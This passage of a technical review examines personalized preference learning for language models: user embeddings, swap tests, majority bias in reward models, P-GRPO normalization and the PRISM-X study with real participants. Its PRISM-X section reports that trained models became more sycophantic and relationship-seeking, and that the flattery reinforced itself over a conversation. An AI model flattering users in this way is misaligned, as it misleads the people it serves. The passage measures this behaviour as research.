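SPL's gain of nearly five percentage points over a single score comes from data in which each user always chooses the answer that GPT-4 scored higher on one of four qualities: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. A user who chooses by honesty, for example, ignores how helpful the answer is. Real people weigh several qualities at once, change their minds and care about things that none of these scores measure. The encoder also only has to work out which of four rules a user follows, which is much easier than its task would be with real users.

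Kim and Kim tested one kind of inconsistency by reversing a random quarter of the choices. The smaller model's accuracy barely changed, at 61.4%. With the same reversals but no adaptive conditioning, accuracy fell to 58.1%, although 80% of the dimensions were still active.

Scarce data hurt SPL more. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, it reached 58.1%, only about one point above both VPL and a single score. Kim and Kim acknowledge that collecting separate comparisons burdens users, and they hope to extend the method to ordinary conversations. They tested only predictions of users' choices, not written answers. Their results show that collapse is avoidable when clear preference types exist, but not how much SPL would help real users, whose choices in the PRISM data have been much harder to predict from an embedding.

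### Replacing one user's embedding with another's

Developers should test any system that uses user embeddings, whatever its training data, by running the same requests with the correct user's embedding, another user's embedding, the population average, and no embedding. If the correct embedding does no better than the average, the system has learned something about users in general but nothing useful about this user.

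*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* reports all these comparisons for LatentPersonal on the HiCUPID benchmark. For each person, the researchers tried the embeddings of five other people chosen at random and averaged the scores. They also trained an ordinary LoRA on the same users' data, without embeddings. The content score is again GPT-4.1 mini's rating out of 10.

| | ROUGE-1, 1 exchange | ROUGE-1, 8 exchanges | Content score, 1 exchange | Content score, 8 exchanges |
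|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right user's embedding | 0.416 | 0.416 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| Population average | 0.379 | 0.385 | 5.64 | 5.63 |
| Another user's embedding | 0.337 | 0.308 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| Shared LoRA, no embedding | 0.371 | 0.371 | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| Embedding set to zero | 0.161 | 0.161 | 3.57 | 3.57 |

LatentPersonal passes, because the right embedding scores highest in every column. But the apparent benefit depends heavily on what the right embedding is compared with. Setting the embedding to zero removes the user's information, but it also removes everything the shared LoRA has learned, since $B\,\text{diag}(0)\,A = 0$, leaving the original Llama model. With one exchange, the population average recovers 85% of the ROUGE-1 gap between zero and the right embedding, so most of that gap does not come from information about the individual.

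The right embedding beats the population average by 0.037, but the margin of error on its score is about 0.04. Comparing the same users under both conditions would probably give a narrower margin, but the paper doesn't report one. With eight exchanges instead of one, the lead in content score rises from 0.31 to 0.61, while the lead in ROUGE-1 shrinks slightly. Using another user's embedding also hurts performance more with eight exchanges, which suggests that embeddings become more specific with more data.

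The content scores also show a problem with using a language model as the judge. Answers written with the wrong person's embedding scored higher for personalization than answers from the shared LoRA, which used no embedding. The paper suggests that such answers still follow patterns that many users like. A judge may therefore give high scores to answers that look personalized even when they suit someone else.

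### Wrong user or wrong topic?

Replacing a user's data with a random user's also changes the subject matter. If Ana's history is about football and Ben's is about politics, a model may classify a football story less accurately with Ben's history simply because it is off-topic. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. Their system compresses six of a user's past news articles into eight vectors for a frozen model with three billion weights, which assigns a new article to one of 15 categories. They compared several replacements for the user's own history.

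| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and similar in wording | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The model scores 10.1 percentage points higher with the user's own history than with a randomly swapped one. Most of this gap is harm from the misleading history, since the model with a random history scores 7.9 points lower than a model trained without histories. The right history improves on that baseline by only 2.3 points. Hiding the history from a model trained with it makes the benefit appear about twice as large, at 4.8 points, because that model never learned to work without one.

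Matching the topic removes nearly all of the remaining effect. A synthetic history assembled from the articles of about six strangers did only 0.9 points worse than the user's own. This means that the vectors contain little that a short list of topics wouldn't, though the history still has some value, since an interest in football is a fact about Ana.

The model may also use a history only to identify the user. Romanova and colleagues permanently assigned each user the history of a similar person and trained a model on those histories. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as with the users' own histories. No two users received the same history, so the model could have learned during training which user's habits went with each one.

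This would give no advantage with new users, and the results for them were weaker. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data, but by 0.65 points for new people, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Swapping in a random user still lowered accuracy for new people by 7.9 points, so the usual test would have suggested strong personalization. These results come from one classification task in which the article provides most of the answer, and a writing task might depend more on the individual. In a small pilot on film tags, however, a user's own history again did no better than a similar user's.

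### What an average score can hide

A benchmark's average score combines cases in which personal information matters with cases in which it doesn't. On the two-type data, Kim and Kim reported 62.66% for VPL and 62.59% for a model with no user information, so VPL's score alone isn't evidence of successful personalization. In the news experiment, hiding the user's history lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average. It lowered accuracy by 9.7 points for articles whose category appeared in the history, but raised it slightly for the rest, which made up nearly half of the total.

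*Less Is Personal* (2026) gives an example with text profiles instead of embeddings. Replacing a user's profile with one from another person with similar content lowered an overall quality index only from 100.0 to 99.1, but the profile's contribution to predicting the user's real text fell by about 40%, from 0.041 to 0.024 per token. Most of what the index measures evidently doesn't depend on having the right person's profile.

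## How a shared training objective treats conflicting preferences

A user embedding lets a model answer each person differently, but the weights that turn the embedding into an answer are trained on one loss averaged over all users. Wang and colleagues object that such a loss favors common preferences over rare ones. The effect is clearest in a model without embeddings.

Suppose 70% of users are like Ben and always choose the long answer to a question about mortgages, while 30% are like Ana and always choose the short one. A reward model with no information about the user has to settle on one gap $d$ between the long answer's score and the short one's. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

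$$-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which makes $d = \ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The model therefore predicts a 30% chance that Ana will choose the short answer, although she always chooses it.

Li and colleagues prove that, for any pair of answers that several users have judged, the predicted probability for an answer equals the share of users who chose it, as long as the model can give each answer any score. They also prove that the prediction error is larger for the minority, and that the minority's error grows with the size of the majority. In this example, the prediction is off by 70 percentage points for Ana and 30 for Ben. With a 90/10 split, it would be off by 90 and 10.

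Li and colleagues call this majority voting, but the reward model still records the minority's 30%. Most of the minority's influence disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best language model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

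If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, the new model is $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$ times as likely to write the long one as the short one. With $\beta = 1$, that ratio is 7 to 3, the same as the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 4,800 to 1, so Ana almost never gets a short answer.

### When there are more than two answers

With three or more answers to a prompt, one score per answer can't always match the vote share for every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the votes against the alternatives.

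The winner under this rule may not be the majority's favorite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favoring "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support". Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while 40% prefer medium, then long, then short. The short answer gets 60% of the votes against each rival. The medium answer gets 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%, so it wins. The fitted model gives the medium answer a 58% chance of beating the short one, although only 40% of users prefer it.

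Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such a rule can reward dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to like the medium answer least, its average would fall to 40% and their favorite would win.

The rule also doesn't account for how much people care. In the paper's example, a company asks students whether its college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of its customers are well off and would prefer to read about something else. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it then has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the votes are against it, so the model learns a reward gap of −1.39 and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

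Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO. A user embedding avoids the need for this ranking, though it doesn't make the ranking recoverable. If the model can tell which students have low incomes, it can mention the grant to them without weighing their gain against other students' annoyance.

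Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the user's identity or the instructions that raters received. They tested the effect of differing instructions on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then gave the trained reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A model trained on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness choices did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

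Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when raters disagree. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can use this drop to detect hidden context, but Poddar and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which user wants which answer.

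### Disagreement or indifference?

A developer who has only one comparison from each person can't even tell whether people disagree. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a simple proof. If half the users have preferences $e$ and the other half have exactly the opposite, $-e$, then the overall vote on every pair is

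$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(e \cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-e \cdot d) = \tfrac12,$$

where $d$ is now the difference between the two answers' features. A population in which nobody cares would produce the same votes.

Offering three answers removes the ambiguity. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer score 2, 0 and −2 for half the users and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. If the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score, each user picks the medium answer 12% of the time, and the short and long answers each get 44% of the votes. Indifferent users would pick each answer a third of the time. More generally, the paper uses a theorem from econometrics to show that if infinitely many users each choose once among three answers, their choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, provided that rewards are linear in known features and the answers vary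 enough.

The paper presents this as a basic limit of binary comparisons for personalization, but the limit is less severe when the developer knows which choices came from the same person. In the example above, someone asked twice to choose between the short and medium answers would choose the same one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone indifferent. User embeddings depend on knowing which choices belong together. Each user still has to supply several choices, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when a form doesn't allow ties, people with no preference must still pick an answer, and their picks can look like lasting differences in taste.

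Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method that needs no embeddings. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type of user, and repeats two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type. If Ana has picked the short answer three times, and the two types pick it 80% and 20% of the time, she belongs to the first type with probability $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or 98%. The second step trains each copy by DPO on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities.

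For people whose type is unknown, the researchers combine the copies into a single model that minimizes the largest regret across types, where regret is the reward a type loses by not having its own copy. Suppose Ana and Ben each lose one point when they get the other's preferred length. With the 70/30 split, always writing long answers gives an average regret of 0.3, but Ana's type, the minority, bears all of it. Writing each length half the time gives both types a regret of 0.5, which lowers the minority's regret from 1 but raises the average.

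### What an embedding repairs, and what remains

An embedding that distinguishes Ana from Ben removes the conflict in the opening example, because the reward gap can then be positive for Ben and negative for Ana. The average loss falls from 0.61 to nearly zero.

Training may still not reach that solution. For each comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigns to the user's actual choice. Suppose users like Ben supply 90 comparisons and users like Ana supply 10. At first the model assigns every choice a probability of 50%, so the gradient magnitudes sum to 45 for Ben's group and 5 for Ana's. The shared weights mostly learn what users like Ben prefer, and if the model learns to ignore the embedding at this stage, it applies those preferences to users like Ana too.

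But this imbalance partly corrects itself. Once the model predicts the choices of users like Ben with 99% confidence, their total pull falls to 0.9. If the model still assigns a probability of 50% to the choices of users like Ana, their total pull is still 5, so they now influence training more. This correction works only if the model has enough capacity left to learn the minority's preferences.

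Capacity can be a stricter limit. Suppose a system like matrix factorization has room for only one shared direction, and 90 users differ in how long they like their answers while 10 differ in how formal they like them. If both groups' preferences are equally strong, using the direction for length removes nine times as much squared error as using it for formality. The 10 users' preferences would have to be three times as strong for formality to be an equally good choice. Otherwise, their embeddings can only place them on a scale for length, which they don't care about.

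Differences in reward scale create another imbalance. If Ben's rewards range from 0 to 10 and Ana's from 0 to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning gets ten times the gradient from Ben's answers, even though there may be no more to learn from them. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), which compared tasks rather than users, found that tasks with larger gradients didn't improve more. Poddar and colleagues remove the differences in scale by converting rewards to probabilities.

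Studies of personalized reward models disagree about how much minorities lose in practice. *PAFO* (2026) reports that three such models were substantially less accurate for people with rare preference styles, even though the models received information about the user. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studied one shared model that each user then fine-tunes on their own data. The shared model was a good starting point when the groups were about equal in size, but otherwise it drifted towards the majority, and fine-tuning it for individual users became much slower.

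*P-GenRM* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It sorted PRISM's participants into groups of very unequal size, and its accuracy was 65.2% when groups were weighted equally and 65.3% when examples were. Small groups therefore did about as well as large ones. But the method's own clustering defined these groups, so people with unusual tastes wouldn't show up as a minority if it placed them in a large group.

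### Normalizing by a group's reward history

Wang and colleagues change how reinforcement learning treats rewards from different kinds of user. Their method, Personalized GRPO or P-GRPO, modifies GRPO's advantage. Without its tiny constant, that advantage is $\hat A_i = (R_i - m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the answers just sampled. P-GRPO instead divides users into preference groups and keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of all the rewards that group $c$ has received during training. The advantage becomes

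$$\tilde A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} = \frac{s}{\sigma_c}\,\hat A_i + \frac{m - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

Subtracting and adding $m$ in the numerator gives the right-hand side. The first term is GRPO's advantage, rescaled. The second is a shift that is the same for every answer in the sample, and it is positive when the sample did better than the preference group usually does.

The argument for the change is that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose three answers for Ana earn rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three for Ben earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives the advantages when the system normalizes each person's rewards separately and when it pools all six.

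| | Ana, 0.7 | Ana, 0.8 | Ana, 0.9 | Ben, 0.2 | Ben, 0.3 | Ben, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.95 | −0.57 |

Pooling gives Ana's worst answer a positive advantage and Ben's best answer a negative one. With three samples each, the model would learn hardly anything useful about what Ben likes.

### Does GRPO pool users?

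Ordinary GRPO already produces the first row of that table, because it samples each group of answers for one prompt, and in a personalized system the prompt comes with one user's information. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a figure in which a single batch mean is computed over both a majority and a minority, but in their equations and algorithm, each group of answers is sampled for one preference and one prompt. The pooled row describes GRPO only if a developer mixes several users' answers in the same group.

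If each group of answers has one user, P-GRPO differs from GRPO in what it subtracts and what it divides by. The subtraction makes no difference on average. For any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so pushing them all up equally has no effect on average, though it adds or removes noise in any one sample.

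Suppose Ben's group has a historical mean reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. On an easy question, three answers earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so P-GRPO gives them advantages of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The update raises the probability of all three, including the worst. Over many samples, the effect of this shared positive offset averages out. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) makes the same distinction for GRPO and related methods, where changing the scale alters the expected update but shifting the baseline alters only its variance.

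GRPO's baseline depends slightly on the answer being scored, because the mean includes that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only multiplies the centered reward by $(G-1)/G$ compared with a mean that leaves the answer out. Changing the learning rate would have the same effect. P-GRPO's running mean also includes the current answer, but each answer's influence fades as the history grows.

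This leaves the divisor. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards and exact averages, GRPO's expected update is the ordinary gradient for each prompt divided by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. For P-GRPO the divisor is the preference group's standard deviation:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \text{P-GRPO: } \frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma_c},$$

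where $J_x$ is the average reward for prompt $x$. Within a preference group, P-GRPO divides every prompt by the same number. Apart from a constant for each group, its expected update is therefore that of Dr. GRPO, an existing variant that drops the division altogether. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two.

Changing the divisor could still be useful, because when answers are nearly equal, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise. If Ben's three answers earn 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the history above, P-GRPO gives Ben's answers −0.05, 0 and 0.05. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the way GRPO magnifies such small differences as one of the method's distortions. Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that GRPO weakens the gradient from preferences with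 little variation in reward.

Their numerical example doesn't support the claim either. They calculate that for three preference groups whose answers pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. But P-GRPO would give the same sizes, because the historical standard deviation for a group with pass rate $\rho$ is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is also GRPO's divisor in this example. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, dividing by the standard deviation helps groups with very high or low pass rates. A prompt with a 10% pass rate gets 60% of the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, and would get only 36% without the division.

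Tests on mathematics problems don't settle which divisor is better. Ge and colleagues found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than using one global divisor or no divisor in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but found no clear difference in a model with seven billion.

### Choosing the next film

Wang and colleagues' main experiment uses MovieLens. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model receives a text description of a user's age range, gender and occupation, along with the films they watched most recently, and predicts which of four films they watched next. P-GRPO itself has no user embedding. The researchers compared it with VPL, which has one, and with stratified GRPO, which normalizes by preference group but only within the current batch. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the groups.

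| | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO, ten groups | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, one group for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| P-GRPO, ten random groups | 72.0% | 18.4 |

The comparison with VPL is the most direct evidence for the criticism of user embeddings. VPL was almost as accurate as P-GRPO overall, but its gap was twice as large, so it apparently improved the average while serving some people much worse than others. If the criticism is right, the worst-served group should be small, but the paper doesn't report whether it was.

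P-GRPO scores 3.8 percentage points higher than GRPO. Using a reward history with a single group for everyone accounts for 1.1 of those points, and dividing users into ten groups adds the other 2.7. Neither of the differences between P-GRPO and GRPO seems large enough to explain the 2.7 points. If the groups' training rewards were about as far apart as their test accuracies under GRPO, say 65% and 77.5%, their standard deviations would be 0.48 and 0.42. Dividing by these would change the relative weight of the two groups by only 14%. Subtracting ten separate means instead of one would remove at most about 2% of the variance in rewards.

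Some of the gain may be luck. The significance test ($p = 0.009$ against GRPO) compares answers to the same test questions, so it doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could be considerable. Random groups should all have about the same reward history, which makes them equivalent to a single group, as Wang and colleagues note. Yet the two versions differ by a percentage point in accuracy, and their gaps are 18.4 and 10.1 points. That much variation also weakens the evidence from VPL's gap of 23.2. The paper's text gives different accuracies for what appears to be the same four-film test, 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO, which would nearly halve the gain.

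On the other hand, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the group labels with random ones, from 75.7% with none replaced to 75.2% at 25%, 74.3% at 50%, 73.9% at 75% and 72.0% at 100%. With 5 to 25 groups, accuracy stayed between 75.2% and 76.1%. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce such consistent results, so the labels probably do help, though the paper's theory doesn't explain why.

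The researchers formed the groups by clustering users on age, gender and occupation, which the prompt already contains. Two programmers of the same age may have opposite tastes in film, so the experiment tests P-GRPO on groups whose preferences may differ only slightly.

### Writing reviews and describing songs

In the other experiments, the model is rewarded for writing text that resembles a reference. In the synthetic data, seven invented people with different tastes and writing styles review songs. For Goodreads, the model writes a book review, and for KGRec it describes the song a listener will play next. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in single words.

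| | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO | Gemma-2B, GRPO | Gemma-2B, P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Goodreads | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| KGRec | 0.434 | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

P-GRPO scored at least as high as GRPO in every case, but the difference was very small in half of them. On Goodreads, its ROUGE-L scores were slightly lower than GRPO's with both models. With the larger model, its ROUGE-2 score on KGRec is 0.107 in the paper's text but 0.086 in the detailed results, compared with 0.079 for GRPO.

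Wang and colleagues also had two language models judge pairs of answers, using three versions of the instructions. The judges preferred P-GRPO's answers 67% to 75% of the time on Goodreads and 50% to 56% on KGRec. The Goodreads result is stronger but less relevant to personalization, because Goodreads has no user profiles. The researchers instead grouped the reviews by star rating, and the prompt states the rating that the review should have. A "preference group" is therefore everyone who gave a book two stars, for example, and the same reader can belong to different groups for different books.

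### Known and stable groups

P-GRPO requires a known preference group for each user during training, and it assumes that the groups differ in their rewards and stay the same over time. Too many groups leave too little data for each. With 50 groups on MovieLens, accuracy fell to 74.1% and the gap rose to 26.9 points.

A running mean over all of training also goes out of date as the model improves. If a group's average reward has risen steadily from 0.3 to 0.6, its running mean is 0.45, and even a typical answer now gets a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues consider this shift a useful signal of progress, but by the argument above it doesn't change the expected update.

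In their work on agents for individual users, Zhang and colleagues keep a reward history for each person instead of each group and give recent rewards more weight. They use this history only for the part of the reward that depends on the user's taste, and score general quality as GRPO does. For the personal part, they subtract either the mean of the current answers or a floor slightly below the user's historical mean, whichever is higher. If the floor is 0.5 and the current answers average 0.55, the baseline is 0.55, as in GRPO. If they average 0.3, the baseline is 0.5, and most or all of the answers get negative advantages. Like Wang and colleagues, they justify the method by arguing that GRPO pools baselines across users, so the same objection applies.

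Neither method changes how much data each kind of user contributes, so most updates still fit the model to the kind of user who supplies the most prompts. Developers can address that imbalance more directly by limiting the number of examples per person, as YouTube did for its recommender, or by giving rare groups more weight in the loss.

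## Tests with real people and against written profiles

Most of the results so far come from logged behaviour, simulated users or language models acting as judges. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues instead asked real people to compare a model trained with their own user embeddings against three alternatives.

### The PRISM-X experiment

The 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset rated language models' answers in late 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them returned for a second study. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, although nearly half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. The session took 52 minutes on average.

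Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights
- a Llama model with a text profile of the person in its prompt
- the generic model after DPO training on everyone's pooled PRISM choices
- the generic model after P-DPO training on the same choices, with ten soft tokens for each person

Participants did this four times: once on any topic they liked, once on something important to them, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM training data hadn't covered. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw the four answers side by side and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each model, though nobody paid.

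| | Generic | Text profile | Pooled training | Personal embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite first answer | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Rating, compared with generic | | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly price, compared with generic | | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |
| Length of first answer, in characters | 306 | 262 | 355 | 355 |

The two trained models also did better than the generic one on emotional wellbeing, so their advantage extended beyond the subjects in the training data.

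### The 1.46-point margin

Unlike the generic model, the model with personal embeddings was trained on PRISM's choices and receives an embedding of the person it is talking to. The pooled model was trained on the same data but receives no embedding, so comparing it with the generic model isolates the effect of the training. Training accounted for three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The embeddings added the remaining 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8.

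Other measures give weaker evidence of the same difference. The rankings imply a 51% chance (interval 49% to 53%) that a participant would place the model with embeddings above the pooled one. The differences in first choices and in price fall just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

The margin also depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, a model failed to produce an answer, most often the pooled model. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. If the analysis ignored failures, the embeddings would appear to add 4.0 points. The figure of 1.46 comes from adjusting for them statistically. Dropping the affected conversations instead reduces the margin to 0.9, dropping every trial that contained a failure reduces it to 0.7, and dropping every affected participant reduces it to 0.4.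 The standard error is about 0.7 throughout, so none of these three margins is clearly different from zero.

A cleaner test would have given some participants another person's embedding, or the generic embedding that P-DPO learns for unknown users. Without that comparison, the 1.46 points could include effects of P-DPO training unrelated to the individual. The researchers also trained each model only once.

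Changes in taste over the two years probably don't explain the small margin. When participants saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Scarce data may explain more of it, since PRISM has only a handful of conversations per person. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the margin is also small because people reveal some of their preferences through what they ask. If people who ask about religion tend to like cautious answers, a pooled model can learn to be cautious about religion without knowing who is asking.

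Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on people with conflicting preferences might make the model worse for each of them, but on average participants clearly preferred the pooled model to the generic one. Pooled training could still have served a minority badly without this showing in the average.

### Longer, warmer and more flattering answers

Both trained models wrote longer answers than the generic model, and people tended to choose longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The trained models' first answers were 49 characters longer, and that difference alone predicts odds about 1.25 times as high. The actual odds were 1.31 times as high for the pooled model and 1.46 times as high for the model with embeddings.

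When the researchers adjusted for length, those figures fell to 1.02 and 1.14. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining advantage of the model with embeddings as a sign that embeddings capture more than a preference for long answers. The first choices support this, but the final rankings don't, because each trained model's odds of ranking first were 1.19 times the generic model's after the same adjustment. The adjustment also reduced the embeddings' margin over pooled training in the ratings to 0.7 points.

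Training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the other two models, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity.

With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the increase in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so they give only a rough idea of why people liked the trained models. They suggest that much of the appeal came from more useful answers, and some from flattery and warmth.

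Sycophancy also reinforced itself during conversations. After a more flattering answer, the user's next message tended to be slightly more agreeable, and after a more agreeable message, the model's next answer tended to be slightly more flattering. The model with personal embeddings scored highest of the four on sycophancy, but only 0.08 points above the pooled model in conversations with at least three user messages, after an adjustment for how sycophantic the preceding messages were. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show whether sycophantic answers harm people over months of use.

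People were poor at telling which model had information about them. They chose both their favorite first answer and the one that felt most personalized, and in 79% of trials these were the same. They rated the pooled model, which had no information about them, 5.5 points above the generic model for seeming to know their preferences. The model with their text profile scored 3.9 points below it. Asking users whether an assistant feels personalized therefore mostly measures whether they like it.

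### How fair was the test of text profiles?

The text profiles did worse than no personalization, but this result is weak evidence about text profiles in general. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. The model had either 8 or 70 billion weights, and the profile contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus the person's own statement and GPT-4o's summary of their PRISM choices.

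The larger model, with 70 billion weights, was rated 6.0 points below the smaller one, a bigger difference than any between the generic and trained models. The published estimates imply that the eight-billion-weight model with a profile scored only about one point below the generic model of the same size, so most of the text profiles' low ratings come from the 70-billion-weight versions. No participant saw the larger model without a profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the model.

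Length was again a factor. All the prompts told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, and the models with profiles wrote the shortest answers. Their first answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's. That difference alone predicts that their odds of being chosen would be 0.82 times the generic model's. The actual odds were 0.80 times as high, or 0.98 times after adjusting for length, so the profiles themselves seem to have made little difference.

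Kirk and colleagues didn't optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Fifty-word answers also leave little room to use a profile. If Ben wants the repayment formula and a worked example, an answer that short can't include them, even if the model knows he wants them.

The PRISM-X profiles may also have had the wrong contents, since they described people's tastes but included no responses that those people had liked. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined profiles made of a person's past requests and the responses that the person wrote or approved. In tests with a small model, Flan-T5-base, most of the benefit came from the responses. Pairing them with the wrong requests usually made little difference, and leaving the requests out made room for more responses. On film tags, using responses alone raised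 the F1 score from 0.571 to 0.626.

### Being asked and being watched

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalizing a model on how useful, comfortable and respectful of their autonomy each would be. The table gives the average of the three scores, out of 100.

| Source of the information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
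| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic facts | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, through a camera | 36 |

People preferred methods that ask them what they want over methods that infer it. P-DPO does well by this standard because it learns from ratings, and a text profile written by the user does slightly better. The encoders that learn from behaviour logs and an assistant that compiles its memory from past chats resemble the less popular options. People saw that using chat history was useful but rated it lower for comfort and autonomy.

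### Simulated users as judges

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, values and statement about AI behaviour. It then ranked the models, either after reading the real person's four conversations or after holding its own.

The researchers compared each simulated ranking with the real person's using Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs. If the two rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

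$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}.$$

Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers also compared each person's ranking with the order implied by that person's own ratings.

| | Average $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person's ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
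| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

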